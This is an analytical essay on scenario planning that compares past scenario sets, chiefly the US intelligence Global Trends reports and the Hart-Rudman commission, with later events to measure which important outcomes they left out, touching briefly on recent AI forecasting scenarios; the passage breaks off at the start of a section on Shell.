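# Why sets of AI risk scenarios tend to leave out what actually happens

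## What is a scenario set, and what counts as leaving out the outcome?

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for an uncertain future in which planners describe several versions of it and ask what they would do in each. American military analysts developed the practice in the 1950s, oil companies took it up around 1970, and governments, intelligence agencies and businesses now use it routinely. A scenario is one of these versions, usually told as a sequence of events, and its writers do not claim that it will happen. One exercise normally produces two to five scenarios. Together they form a scenario set, the range of futures that the exercise gives its users to prepare for.

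Since 2021 several writers have used scenarios to think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A common complaint about older scenario sets is that they left out the events that mattered most to their users. If the complaint is fair and also applies to AI scenarios, people may now be preparing for the wrong futures. But it may be unfair, because some sets did contain the outcome and some omissions harm nobody. Testing the complaint requires knowing how people make a scenario set and which gaps should count.

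Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found more agreement than scholars' long-standing complaints about the lack of a shared definition suggest. Scenarios concern the future and forces outside the planner's control, are possible and plausible, take the form of a story, and come in sets whose members are meaningful alternatives to one another. The last property matters most here because it makes omission a fault of the set rather than of any single story. A story about a trade war doesn't need to include an earthquake if another story in the set does.

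### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, wrote hypothetical accounts of how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. According to Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten gave these accounts the name "scenarios", a film term that Hollywood had already replaced with "screenplay". Kahn reportedly liked the word because it suggested making up a story more than making a forecast. He co-founded a think tank, the Hudson Institute, in 1961, according to an evaluation of his forecasts by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and his subject widened from war to society at large.

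Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios in 1967 as "hypothetical sequences of events" that direct attention to causes and points of decision. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008) quotes the two questions that Kahn and Wiener wanted a scenario to answer: how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. Kahn and Wiener's own set of scenarios for the year 2000, published in the 1967 Daedalus issue *Toward the Year 2000*, consisted of a "Standard World", which continued existing trends without surprises, and eight variations in which nations grew more integrated, turned inward or fell into greater disarray.

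Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French company, knew of Kahn's work and wanted to try it in business. Shell's planning system looked six years ahead and in effect assumed that existing trends would continue. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes the trial, which considered two uncertainties about the French market. One was how much natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, would be available. The other was whether France would keep the rules that favoured its national oil companies. Combining two possible outcomes for each gave four scenarios.

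| | France keeps its oil rules | France liberalises |
|---|---|---|
| Little gas | Weak rival fuel, restricted market share | Weak rival fuel, open market |
| Much gas | Strong rival fuel, restricted market share | Strong rival fuel, open market |

Wack thought the exercise produced only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting" strategies, one per box. A later set of four scenarios for the whole Shell group covered a wide range and was internally consistent, meaning that the elements of each story did not contradict one another, but top managers still could not use it. Wack's team then began to look for what they called predetermined elements, events that had already happened but whose consequences had not yet arrived. In Wack's example, heavy rain on the upper Ganges means a flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days later. The planners wrote stories about the rest only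 after they had identified what was already on its way.

### The matrix and the branching story

Crossing two uncertainties nevertheless became the standard method. Bishop, Hines and Collins counted more than two dozen techniques in *The current state of scenario development* and regretted that most practitioners knew only this one. They credit Wack with creating it, which seems hard to reconcile with his own account of the French trial. Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner, popularised the method in a 1991 book and through the consultancy Global Business Network.

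In Farber and Lakhtakia's version of Schwartz's steps, planners build a two-axis matrix by first picking a focal issue, such as a company's investment or a government's rules for a new technology. They list the influences close to it (customers, competitors, regulators) and then the larger forces that act on those influences. They rank all of these by importance and uncertainty. The two forces that rank highest on both become the axes, and the planners write a story for each of the four quadrants that explains why its elements behave as they do. All four stories include whatever the planners regard as predetermined.

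Most of the selection happens in the ranking, which may reduce thirty forces to two axes. The other twenty-eight can still appear as background detail in a story, but the procedure doesn't require the writers to vary them, and it provides no way to include a force that nobody listed.

Bishop and colleagues distinguish scenarios that describe an end state from those that describe a chain of events, which some futurists call future histories. A matrix usually fixes the end states and leaves the writer to invent a path to each. In a branching narrative, the writer starts from the present, asks what would probably happen next, writes it down, and asks again. The story may split where a decision looks finely balanced. The writer has to be specific about order and timing, which a matrix does not require. But the narrative explores one path closely and hardly covers anything off that path, and if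 it has two endings, they share every event before the split.

### Three works on AI

The best-known AI scenarios follow the narrative pattern. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published the blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year future history of 2022 to 2026. He aimed to write the most realistic detailed history he could. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond but, by his own account, "chickened out".

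Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024 to warn and persuade. It is more an argument than a story, and as a scenario set it has only one member. Aschenbrenner extrapolated the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He then described a rapid step from AGI to superintelligence and a national AI project under the US government.

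"AI 2027", of April 2025, is Kokotajlo's sequel, written with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In the summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the team call the scenario their "best guess" and say that they drew on trend extrapolation, wargames and comments from experts. The story follows an invented American company, at first in steps of a few months and then month by month. Up to the end of 2026 it relies on straight-line trends. After that, AI systems speed up AI research, and the team warn that their uncertainty rises sharply. Their median guess is that AI will surpass all humans at all tasks during 2027, but they think it could happen about five times slower or faster. Late in the story, it splits into two endings. In one, the race continues and humanity loses control to its AI systems. In the other, the leading company slows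 down and people keep control, though only a few of them hold it.

### Coverage and accuracy

Accuracy and coverage are two measures for judging a scenario set afterwards. Accuracy is the share of a scenario's statements that came true. Coverage is the share of ultimately important events that appear in at least one scenario in the set. People often confuse the two, but one can be high while the other is low.

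In an invented example, a regional hospital writes two scenarios in 2015 for the next ten years. They contain twenty checkable statements about ageing patients, budgets, staffing and equipment, and eighteen come true, so accuracy is 90 per cent. In 2025 the managers list the events that forced them to abandon a plan: a pandemic, a nurses' strike, an attack on the computer system and a merger with a nearby hospital. Only the merger was in the scenarios, so coverage is 25 per cent. Now suppose a consultant had offered four lurid scenarios containing forty statements, of which eight came true. Their accuracy is only 20 per cent, but they included the pandemic, the strike and the computer attack, so their coverage is 75 per cent, and a manager who acted on them would have done better over the decade.

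Accuracy and coverage are both easy to inflate. A writer can raise accuracy by filling a scenario with safe statements, and can raise coverage by adding scenarios until one fits, so a coverage figure means little without the number of scenarios. It also matters how seriously the writers treated an event. In 1973 Wack and his colleagues gave Shell's managers two "phantom" scenarios, in which a disruption of the oil supply arrived five or fifteen years late. The planners regarded both as illusions and included them to measure how much the company would regret preparing too early. If one of them had come true, the set would technically have covered it, even though its authors had told everyone to discount it.

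### Which omissions matter

Any sufficiently detailed scenario gets some details wrong. Shell's 1972 scenarios put an oil supply disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. If every such error counted as leaving out the outcome, every scenario set ever written would fail, and we would learn nothing about the method. An omission is damaging, rather than trivial, if considering the omitted event would have changed what the scenarios' users chose to do.

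The social scientist Fred Charles Iklé worked out most of this in another essay in the 1967 Daedalus issue. He wrote about "guiding predictions", which people make to choose between courses of action, and held that they may leave out any feature of the future whose consequences do not depend on the choice. They may still need to include things that people cannot prevent. In Iklé's example, people may be unable to stop the climate from warming, but they can still choose among remedies, so a guiding prediction should include the warming.

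Iklé also described the table that decision theorists use, with possible states of the world as columns, available actions as rows, and the value of each outcome in the cells. A scenario set supplies the columns. Here is such a table for the invented hospital, with made-up values.

| | Steady ageing | Budget squeeze | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge day surgery | 10 | 4 | −20 |
| Build a ward that converts to isolation | 8 | 3 | 6 |

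Day surgery is the better plan in both of the first two columns, so the choice is only in doubt once the third is added. A manager who divides the remaining probability evenly between ageing and budget squeeze should then prefer the ward if the chance of a pandemic is above about 5.5 per cent. One who distrusts probabilities and just avoids the worst cell should prefer the ward however small that chance is. Leaving out the pandemic was therefore damaging, while leaving out a new parking regulation was trivial because it would cost the same under either plan. Decision theory provides no method for choosing the columns, as Iklé pointed out, and choosing them is the task of scenario writing.

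Damaging omissions come in three forms, and the writings of Kahn's circle happen to illustrate all of them.

A scenario set most plainly leaves out the outcome when it omits the event that happens. Kahn and Wiener deliberately left whole classes of events out of their Standard World, including invasion and war, revolution, famine, depression and new mass movements. They admitted that a third of a century without surprises would be very surprising. Their eight variations on the Standard World stayed at or near the same surprise-free course.

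A set can also contain every event that mattered but no scenario in which they happen together. Kahn and Wiener gave each variation a single theme, but conceded that in reality one theme would probably alternate with another, or several would compete at once. The measure can miss this kind of omission, because a list of separate events may show full coverage even when users have never considered two of them happening in the same year. If the combination caused the damage, the list has to include it as its own event.

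A set can also leave out an actor or process, such as a group, an institution or a mechanism, and therefore anything it does. Iklé reread *Recent Social Trends*, an American government study from the early 1930s, and thought its projections remarkably like those of 1965. The only things he found missing were "adolescents and beatniks". Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission, blamed the method, which did little besides extend statistical series. It could not project a youth culture that did not yet exist, because there was no series to extend.

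### "Scenarios are not forecasts"

Many practitioners would object here that a scenario is not a forecast, so it is not refuted when something else happens. In Kahn's classic defence, which Farber and Lakhtakia quote at length, the scenario "is not used as a predictive device" but serves to stimulate and discipline the imagination. On this view, if some scenarios lose touch with reality, critics should criticise those scenarios rather than the method. Even an unrealistic scenario can be useful, because people learn something by working out why it could not happen.

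Kahn's successors have held to this. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) reports that planners at Shell, the research institute SRI International and Global Business Network have for decades opposed attaching probabilities to scenarios, partly because a number makes a plausible story look like a prediction. The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, wrote in the foreword to its 2021 report, *Global Trends*, that the report's five scenarios are "not intended to be predictions" and that the future would invariably unfold in ways it had not foreseen.

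Saying that scenarios are not predictions is a sound reply to complaints about accuracy. At most one of four alternatives can happen, so nobody should mark down a set because the other three didn't. But the same people who disclaim prediction also promise preparation, and that depends on which possibilities the set covers. A school on a flood plain that drills only for fire is badly prepared, even though a fire drill is not a prediction. The Council's foreword also states the aim of helping policymakers and citizens "prepare for an array of possible futures". Aligica's *Uncertainty, Human Action, and Scenarios* lists the functions that Kahn claimed for scenarios, and the first is calling attention to the larger range of possibilities that must be considered. Readers can check whether that range included what later happened.

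In the commission's discussions, Kahn remarked that someone who only describes a future world and gets it wrong bears less responsibility than someone who recommends policy, and that recommendations need checking for ways they might be wrong. A scenario set that a government uses to make policy carries the greater responsibility and needs the same checking, regardless of any disclaimer in its foreword.

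Part of the objection holds. Wack stopped caring whether Shell's scenarios would match what happened and tried instead to change how managers saw the world. A manager with a less fixed view may cope better with an event that none of the scenarios included, and so may a company that keeps spare capacity because of a scenario about something else. Low coverage is therefore evidence of poor preparation, but not proof. A set can also fail Wack's standard. He estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres really acted on the 1972 scenarios.

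The objection carries less weight for the AI works, which mostly do not rely on it. "AI 2027" uses the phrases "we predict" and "best guess". Kokotajlo wrote in his introduction that he hoped the story would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare", which invites readers to judge both how closely it resembles events and how well it helps people prepare.

### Why grading is hard

A retrospective evaluation, which compares an old scenario set with what later happened, is difficult. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains why. The foundation tried to learn from past forecasts of ten years or more and found that it could learn little. One forecast from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast is. Another predicted a central data store with "wide access", which came true in different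 decades depending on whether wide means thousands of users or billions. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the evaluators found two sources that disagreed substantially. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and the people who made or funded the best-known studies seem never to have checked them. Scenario writers have even less reason to be precise, because they disclaim prediction from the start.

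Vagueness does the most harm when combined with hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was foreseeable all along. A friendly reader finds the financial crash in a sentence about "economic turbulence", while a hostile one cannot believe that any competent planner missed it. The bias also affects the list of events that mattered, which somebody has to draw up afterwards, and views of what is important change over time. In 1967 almost everyone writing about the coming decades stressed exploits in outer space, but Iklé wondered in Daedalus whether people in 2000 would notice a new space feat any more than a new dam in Oklahoma. A fair grader would at least write the list of events before reading the scenarios.

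Conditional assumptions cause a more technical problem. Many scenarios, especially those with numbers in them, describe what would happen if something else were true. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, give the example of an airline that projects its earnings for a 2 per cent and a 5 per cent rise in travel, and then sees a rise of 3 per cent. Neither projection was about that world. They split the gap between a projection and the observed result into two parts:

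projection − observation = (projection − what would have happened under the assumption) + (what would have happened under the assumption − observation)

The first bracket is the model's error, and the second is the effect of the world departing from the scenario. The two can cancel. Suppose the airline projected earnings of 100 for the 2 per cent case, earnings in that case would have been 94, and actual earnings at 3 per cent growth were 104. The projection looks only 4 too low, but the model was 6 too high and the departure from the scenario added 10 to earnings. Nobody ever observes the 94, so graders have to estimate it, for instance from places or years where conditions happened to differ.

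Howerton and Lessler care most about the first bracket because they want better models, but the second matters more for asking what a set left out. Even there, the size of the departure does not determine whether the set left out the outcome. The airline's managers could interpolate to growth of 3 per cent, which lies between two cases they had considered, but a year in which air travel nearly stopped would lie outside anything they had thought about.

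Finally, a warning can change what happens. If people read a scenario about an overcrowded school system and build schools, the scenario turns out false because it was useful. Social scientists can sometimes correct an election poll for this feedback by estimating how many voters will switch after hearing the results, but they can't do the same for a story about the next twenty years. Acting on a warning also doesn't always have the intended effect. Iklé recalled a planning group that pressed Washington in the late 1940s to do something about the spread of nuclear weapons. The Atoms for Peace programme followed in 1953, and Iklé thought it brought Israel closer to a bomb. Harold Orlans, another member of the commission, answered that nothing could have held back proliferation by more than a year or two. Neither man could test his view. When a warning does prevent an event, that event isn't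 on the list of events that mattered, so including it doesn't improve the set's score for coverage, and it lowers the scenario's score for accuracy. To judge whether a scenario had an effect, a grader can only look at who read it, what they did next, and whether they gave it as their reason.

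## What did United States intelligence scenarios leave out?

The National Intelligence Council publishes its long-range report, Global Trends, about every four years, in time for a new or returning president. Each edition draws on unclassified material and looks roughly 15 years ahead or a little more. The target years of the first four editions (2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025) have passed, and journalists, scholars and some of the series' own authors have compared the reports with what happened.

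The series began with trends rather than scenarios. Burrows (2021), principal author of three later editions, recalls in *Reading between the lines of the US intelligence community's latest reports* that trends seemed sufficient in the mid-1990s because the council took American leadership for granted. In 1997, the council's analysts wrote that sharp breaks with the past are rare and that "our focus is on evolutionary change". Common Dreams (2008) mocked the line, pointing out that American intelligence had not expected the Soviet collapse of 1991.

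The second edition added four brief alternative futures, which came out of workshops with outside specialists. According to Burrows, by the third edition the council had decided that change was the dominant pattern and that scenarios should be the core of the report.

| Looking to | Published | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1997 | None, only trends |
| 2015 | 2000 | Inclusive Globalization; Pernicious Globalization; Regional Competition; Post-Polar World |
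| 2020 | 2004 | Davos World; Pax Americana; A New Caliphate; Cycle of Fear |
| 2025 | 2008 | A World Without the West; October Surprise; BRICs' Bust-Up; Politics Is Not Always Local |

The scenarios fill only a small part of each report. The rest analyzes population, economics, technology and regional politics, and it contains many of the statements that people later praised or ridiculed. An event can therefore appear in a report but in none of its scenarios, which matters when judging coverage.

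### The reports to 2010 and 2015

The Washington Times (2012) listed things the 1997 analysts got wrong. They did not foresee the Asian financial crisis, which began later that year and spread to Russia and Brazil, or the world financial crisis of 2008. They expected North Korea to be transformed within 15 years and military tension on the peninsula to disappear. They also thought the Russian central government's loss of authority would "not be easily reversed", but Vladimir Putin reversed most of it within a few years of taking office.

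The scenarios correctly predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010. That prediction would count as accurate whether his rule ended through a coup, a heart attack or, as happened, an American invasion, but anyone planning American policy needed to think about the invasion.

The most serious omission in the next edition was the attack of 11 September 2001. The Washington Times reports that the 2015 edition, published only months earlier, expected terrorists to keep attacking American military and diplomatic sites abroad but mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor the possibility of an attack on American soil. The claim about American soil is too broad, because Pavgi's *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* quotes a passage in which the analysts warned that computer networks offered new ways to attack the United States inside its "traditional continental sanctuary",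 and named terrorists among the possible attackers. A warning about computer networks, however, would not have led anyone to look at airports.

The same edition was more accurate about later events. The analysts expected weak states with porous borders to breed terrorism, and loose international networks, helped by information technology, to replace groups that depended on governments. This fairly describes the conditions in which the Islamic State (ISIS) took over parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, but the analysts did not describe a group that would conquer and govern cities.

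The analysts wrote that Iraq might develop a nuclear weapon by 2015 and might test a missile able to carry one to the United States. The passage left out what the United States could do to Iraq, which mattered more. The reason may be institutional. Treverton (2010), in *Making Policy in the Shadow of the Future*, explains that the council, as an intelligence body, could not go on to ask what its trends implied for American policy. People who have to stay out of policy will probably find it awkward to write scenarios that depend on their own government's decisions.

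David Gordon, one of the main authors of the 2015 edition, defended it to Pavgi as a set of "explorations". Gordon said the aim was to understand the large forces underneath events, and that the world changes once something as big as the wars in Iraq or Afghanistan happens. This is a reasonable account of what trend analysis can do, but Gordon also came close to admitting that the report described how the world would develop if nothing very big happened. American officials spent much of their time over the next decade on the two wars.

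### Four stories about 2020

The council consulted hundreds of experts on five continents for the 2020 edition, and presented each scenario as an invented document.

- In Davos World, strong growth led by China and India gives globalisation a less Western character. The document is a letter from the head of the World Economic Forum.
- In Pax Americana, American predominance survives and becomes the basis of a new international order. The document is the diary of a UN secretary-general.
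- In A New Caliphate, a religious movement that crosses borders challenges Western values. The document is a letter from a fictional grandson of Osama bin Laden.
- In Cycle of Fear, alarm about the spread of weapons leads governments to impose intrusive security measures. The document is an exchange of messages between two arms dealers.

Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* is the fullest comparison of the report with what happened. It sorts the report's main claims into right, partly right and wrong.

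It counts the strain on America's alliances among the claims that were right. The analysts expected European allies to put the European Union ahead of NATO and Asian allies to adjust to the rise of China and India, which would force Washington to work out the "acceptable cost" of keeping its alliances. They also expected the United Nations and the international financial institutions to risk becoming obsolete, American power to decline relative to that of other countries, and rivalry with China to intensify. They thought North Korea would have nuclear-capable missiles that could reach the United States well before 2020, and that the crisis would reach a decisive point.

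The scenario Pax Americana contains the most striking match with later events. In it, the secretary-general writes in September 2020 that many Americans are tired of policing the world, and that "America Firster" groups want the UN out of New York. Donald Trump took office in 2017 with "America First" as a slogan. Burrows counts this scenario as a "home run".

Pax Americana deserves most of that credit. It is a good guide to the public mood but a poor one to relations between the governments. In the story, the America Firsters are a pressure group that the American president has to deal with, and none of them is president. A diplomat who had prepared for this scenario would have expected the White House to be an ally against the movement. The National Intelligence Council also noted in the same report that Pax Americana was the scenario in which American and European agreement on fighting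 terrorism would grow much stronger.

Burrows also counts A New Caliphate as a home run, but Defense One grades it "partly right", which seems the better grade. In the scenario, a young preacher proclaims a caliphate that gains followers online and in ungoverned parts of the Muslim world, and even Olympic athletes and a senator's daughter pledge allegiance. ISIS proclaimed a caliphate in 2014 and recruited online from dozens of countries. But the fictional preacher is moderate enough for the pope to seek contact with him, while the founder of the real caliphate led an armed group that had just captured Mosul. Taking the scenario seriously would have usefully led an official to think hard about legitimacy and propaganda, but would have given them no reason to ask whether the Iraqi army could hold a city.

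The analysts also correctly expected charismatic populists to exploit resentment of globalisation's unequal rewards, but they expected this mainly in Latin America and Asia. Two of the most consequential examples were the 2016 votes in the United States and Britain. The omission was damaging for American planners because a populist government in Washington can change American commitments everywhere at once.

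The analysts' clearest mistake was about Russia. They thought its shrinking and unhealthy population would limit its role in the world, and wrote that the prospect of Moscow regaining control over former Soviet states "seems improbable". Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and interfered in the 2016 American election. The analysts had noticed that Putin was encouraging nationalism and expected his successors to use it too, but Putin was still in power in 2020.

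Defense One's list of errors also includes a Palestinian state and a clash between China and Taiwan, which the analysts described but had not happened. These errors reduce the report's accuracy but not its coverage, and a planner in 2005 may still have benefited from thinking through a war over Taiwan.

The last item on the list is an assumption. The analysts generally wrote about growing interconnection as irreversible, although they allowed that a catastrophe could slow or stop globalisation. If planners treat something as settled, they have no reason to vary it between scenarios, so all four scenarios in a set can be wrong in the same direction.

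### Where the pandemic went

The 2020 analysts had a pandemic in mind as one possible catastrophe, and Covid-19 spread around the world in the report's target year. The next edition, released just after Barack Obama's election in 2008, gave a more specific warning. It forecast a global pandemic, as Diplomatic Courier's *Global Trends 2040* notes, and included a box on a new, highly transmissible respiratory disease that would probably emerge where people live crowded together and close to animals, such as in China or Southeast Asia.

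Yet none of the eight scenarios in these two editions is about a pandemic. The four for 2025 are about a bloc of non-Western powers displacing the West, a climate-driven flood in New York, a conflict between China and India over resources, and activist networks that set the international agenda.

The analysts knew about the danger of a pandemic and described it well, but left it out when they chose which possibilities to turn into stories. That mattered because writing a scenario requires working out what happens next, such as which borders close, what runs short and whom the public blames, while readers learn from a warning in a box only that something could happen. The National Intelligence Council wrote in its 2040 edition that earlier editions had forecast new diseases and "even imagined scenarios with a pandemic", but that it had lacked a full picture of how disruptive one would be.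 The 2017 edition did cover a pandemic in one story, "Islands", in which an outbreak in 2023 cuts travel and slows trade. The date was off by only three years, although the disease is a contributing cause in a story about economic stagnation.

Planners may leave such an event out because it looks unlikely. An invented figure shows how misleading that impression can be over a long horizon. If the chance of a severe pandemic is 2 per cent in any one year, the chance of at least one in 15 years is

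1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26 per cent.

It would be hard to argue that a detailed story about China and India fighting over resources was likelier than that.

A better defence of the selection is that the reports are about world politics, and a disease does not by itself determine who will be powerful or how states will treat one another. Scenarios about alignments between states are more useful to foreign-policy officials, but these scenarios vary little besides the alignments. Burrows criticises the five scenarios in the 2040 edition for this, saying they run through the possible relations between the West and China "in an almost mechanical way". He would have liked a deeper treatment of climate change, food shortages or another pandemic, and asks why no scenario considered whether artificial intelligence would empower or disempower people.

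The choice of scenarios also depended on what readers would tolerate. Burrows says that "multipolarity" and American "relative decline" were taboo subjects until the authors "snuck them into" the 2025 edition. In the 2020 edition, they had opened with China and India and put terrorism at the back to draw attention to China, but it didn't get the attention they had hoped for. If the authors were that cautious about a phrase, some scenarios were probably never proposed.

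The council asked the RAND Corporation to comment on a draft of the 2025 edition. Gregory Treverton, whose paper grew out of that review and who later chaired the council, called the report a good projection of current trends and also an illustration of the dangers of projecting. The report forecast continued rapid growth of the world economy, which was reasonable in the middle of 2008 but looked much worse by publication in November. It said little about Mexico, all of it optimistic, although drug violence there was rising sharply. It named the spread of nuclear and precision-guided weapons as a possible source of sudden change but did not pursue the idea, much as with the pandemic. Wirtz and George (2022), in *Assessing Futures Intelligence*, likewise conclude that several analytical biases shaped the 2025 edition, and complain that intelligence scholars and practitioners have spent little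 time on why some important developments "escape notice altogether".

### Would probabilities have helped?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, reviewed the series in *Foreign Policy* in 2012. In the passage reproduced in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting*, they doubted that anyone can forecast 15 to 20 years ahead much better than chance. They did not blame the analysts for finding this hard, but they criticized the reports for making it impossible to learn. A forecast of "multipolarity" by 2025 is so general that almost any year could confirm it. They wanted the council to assign explicit, testable probabilities to possible futures and to run experiments on which methods improve its forecasts.

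They would recommend the experiments even if they were 80 or 90 per cent sure that the reports could not be improved, because the government routinely makes decisions worth billions. As a made-up example, suppose the experiments cost $5 million and have a 10 per cent chance of working, and that success would save 0.1 per cent on decisions worth $100 billion. The expected saving would be $10 million, twice the cost.

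In *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Jon Western doubted that small gains in forecasting accuracy would make the country safer. Western also raised the problem that acting on a forecast can make it false. This problem is serious where American policy strongly affects the outcome, as in Korea, and much less so for the emergence of a virus. Western worried too that better numbers might give officials unwarranted confidence, though no one has shown that they do, and a forecaster who gives a probability of 40 per cent has at least told readers that the outcome is uncertain.

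The more serious limitation for coverage is that forecasters can assign probabilities only to events that somebody has listed. Scoring the 1997 forecasts would have revealed overconfidence about North Korea, but it would not have added the Asian financial crisis to the list.

Horowitz also told The Washington Times that the reports tend to treat the conventional wisdom of the present as a blueprint for the future. After the boom of the late 1990s, for example, *Global Trends 2015* predicted that the world economy would return to the high growth rates of the 1960s and early 1970s. Yet extrapolating from the present can be more accurate than expert judgment. In Tetlock's 20-year study of 284 experts and about 28,000 predictions, the experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation, which suggests that forecasters who want to be accurate should extrapolate more.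 Horowitz acknowledged that there was nothing wrong with starting from the present and that doing better is difficult.

Most trends continue in most years, so extrapolation will be right more often than a clever alternative, but it will miss every break in a trend. A report's main projection can reasonably stay close to the trend if its scenarios depart from it. The National Intelligence Council's caliphate scenario did, but most of its scenarios started from themes already prominent in the main text, such as Asian growth, American power and the spread of weapons.

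### The commission that warned of an attack

The omission of 11 September is harder to excuse because a federal commission had written down something similar in September 1999, more than a year before the 2015 edition. The former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman led the commission, and its first report looked ahead to 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New World Coming* quotes the report's warning that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers".

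In *New World Coming* (1999), the research volume of the U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century, executive director Charles Boyd distinguished three ways of approaching the future. The first is to assume that it will resemble the past, which would have worked well for someone in 1956 looking ahead to 1981. The second is to expect abrupt change and hedge against it, which would have been right in 1925, since depression, world war and nuclear weapons all came by 1950. The third is to look for the causes behind current trends and ask where they lead. The staff mainly took the third approach, and stated as a working assumption that projections based solely on current trends are liable to mislead.

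The commission's staff reasoned that powerful technology was spreading to small groups, that these groups could operate without a state, and that the old separation of national defence from domestic policing left a gap. They concluded that an attack on American cities was to be expected. They had in mind weapons of mass destruction, including engineered germs, whereas the actual attackers used hijacked airliners. That difference matters a great deal for designing airport security, but hardly at all for the commission's question of whether the government was organised to protect people at home.

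The research volume also contains five scenarios: "A Democratic Peace", "Protectionism and Nationalism", "Globalization Triumphant", "Division and Mayhem", and "A Patchwork Future". The warning about American cities is separate from these scenarios and appears in the introduction, as a finding about the next 25 years whatever else happens. The commission therefore shows that official futures work can anticipate such events, but it is weaker evidence for the scenario method, because the staff reached the warning by analysing threats.

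The warning did little good, which shows that people can be unprepared even for an event that a scenario fully covered. In early 2001 the commission proposed a national agency for homeland security, but Congress created such a department only after the attack.

The commission avoided the council's mistake of leaving out sudden breaks, but on China it made the opposite mistake and left out the possibility that things would go on much as they were. The U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century's *Supporting Research and Analysis* considered gradual liberalisation, a rich but authoritarian and nationalist state, and violent collapse. The staff wrote that it was "simply beyond credence" that China could grow by 6 to 10 per cent a year for 25 years under "a sclerotic Chinese Communist Party". By official figures, China grew by about 6 per cent or more in every year from 1999 to 2019, and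 the party still governs.

The commission also published a review of 20 earlier studies of the future of American national security. According to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), all 20 tended to extrapolate current concerns and rarely considered possibilities that could produce startling results. The pattern therefore extends well beyond one agency. The reviewers were writing in 1999, before most of the period the studies covered, so they could describe what the studies focused on but could not count how many important events the studies had missed.

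### Event by event

The table below lists the main cases. "Present" means the writers described the event recognisably, in a scenario or as a main finding. "Partly" means they mentioned it outside the scenarios without following it up, or got an important feature wrong.

| Set | Event | What the writers described | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trends 2010 | Asian financial crisis, 1997 | Nothing | Absent |
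| Global Trends 2010 | World financial crisis, 2008 | Nothing | Absent |
| Global Trends 2015 | Attack of 11 September 2001 | Attacks on American sites abroad, computer attacks at home | Absent |
| Global Trends 2015 | Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Iraq as a possible missile and nuclear power | Absent |
| Global Trends 2015 | Rise of ISIS, 2014 | Weak states and loose networks | Partly |
| Global Trends 2020 | "America First" movement | The same, in Pax Americana | Present |
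| Global Trends 2020 | Caliphate, 2014 | A caliphate under a moderate preacher | Partly |
| Global Trends 2020 | Populist victories in the US and Britain, 2016 | Populism in developing countries | Partly |
| Global Trends 2020 | Annexation of Crimea, 2014 | Russian control of its neighbours, as improbable | Absent |
| Global Trends 2020 | Covid-19 pandemic, 2020 | A pandemic as a threat to globalisation | Partly |
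| Global Trends 2025 | Covid-19 pandemic, 2020 | A new respiratory disease, outside the scenarios | Partly |
| Hart-Rudman, 1999 | Attack of 11 September 2001 | Mass-casualty attacks on American cities | Present |
| Hart-Rudman, 1999 | Long Chinese growth under the Communist Party | The same, as beyond belief | Absent |

Eleven of the table's rows concern the council. Its reports fully covered one of these developments, partly covered five and missed five, so coverage is 9 per cent counting only full hits and 55 per cent counting partial ones too. Most of these rows come from critics looking for failures. Defense One credits the 2020 edition with five broad developments that the table omits: strained alliances, weakened international institutions, American relative decline, rivalry with China and the North Korean crisis. Adding these raises the two figures to 38 and 69 per cent, so the result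 depends heavily on which developments are counted.

The choice of events therefore affects the result more than anything else in the calculation, and neither list is neutral. Defense One mostly started from what the analysts had written and asked whether it came true. This favours the report, because it is easy to forget events that the analysts never mentioned. Its list omits the 2008 financial crisis and the 2011 Arab uprisings. The Washington Times started from famous shocks, which works against any report about slow change. The five added items are also broad tendencies, which are easier to predict correctly than a specific event such as an invasion.

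Whichever list of events is used to judge them, the council's analysts did well on gradual shifts in power and badly on financial crashes, attacks and wars. When they did anticipate a shock, they usually mentioned it in the text around the scenarios rather than in a scenario itself.

How accurate a report looks also depends on when reviewers assess it. When Pavgi interviewed Gordon at the end of 2014, the rouble was collapsing, and Gordon could plausibly say that the 2015 edition had been right to describe Russia as a great power in decline. That defence became much harder after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Defense One published its assessment in the first days of January 2020. It mentioned the report's pandemic warning only in passing, among the things the analysts got wrong, but by April it would probably have listed the warning first among the things they got right.

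## What did corporate and energy scenarios leave out?

The most famous success in scenario planning is Shell's anticipation of the 1973 oil shock. It is largely true that Pierre Wack's team saw the shock coming, but the evidence is weaker for the rest of the popular story, that Shell's managers prepared for it and their rivals were caught out.

### Shell before October 1973

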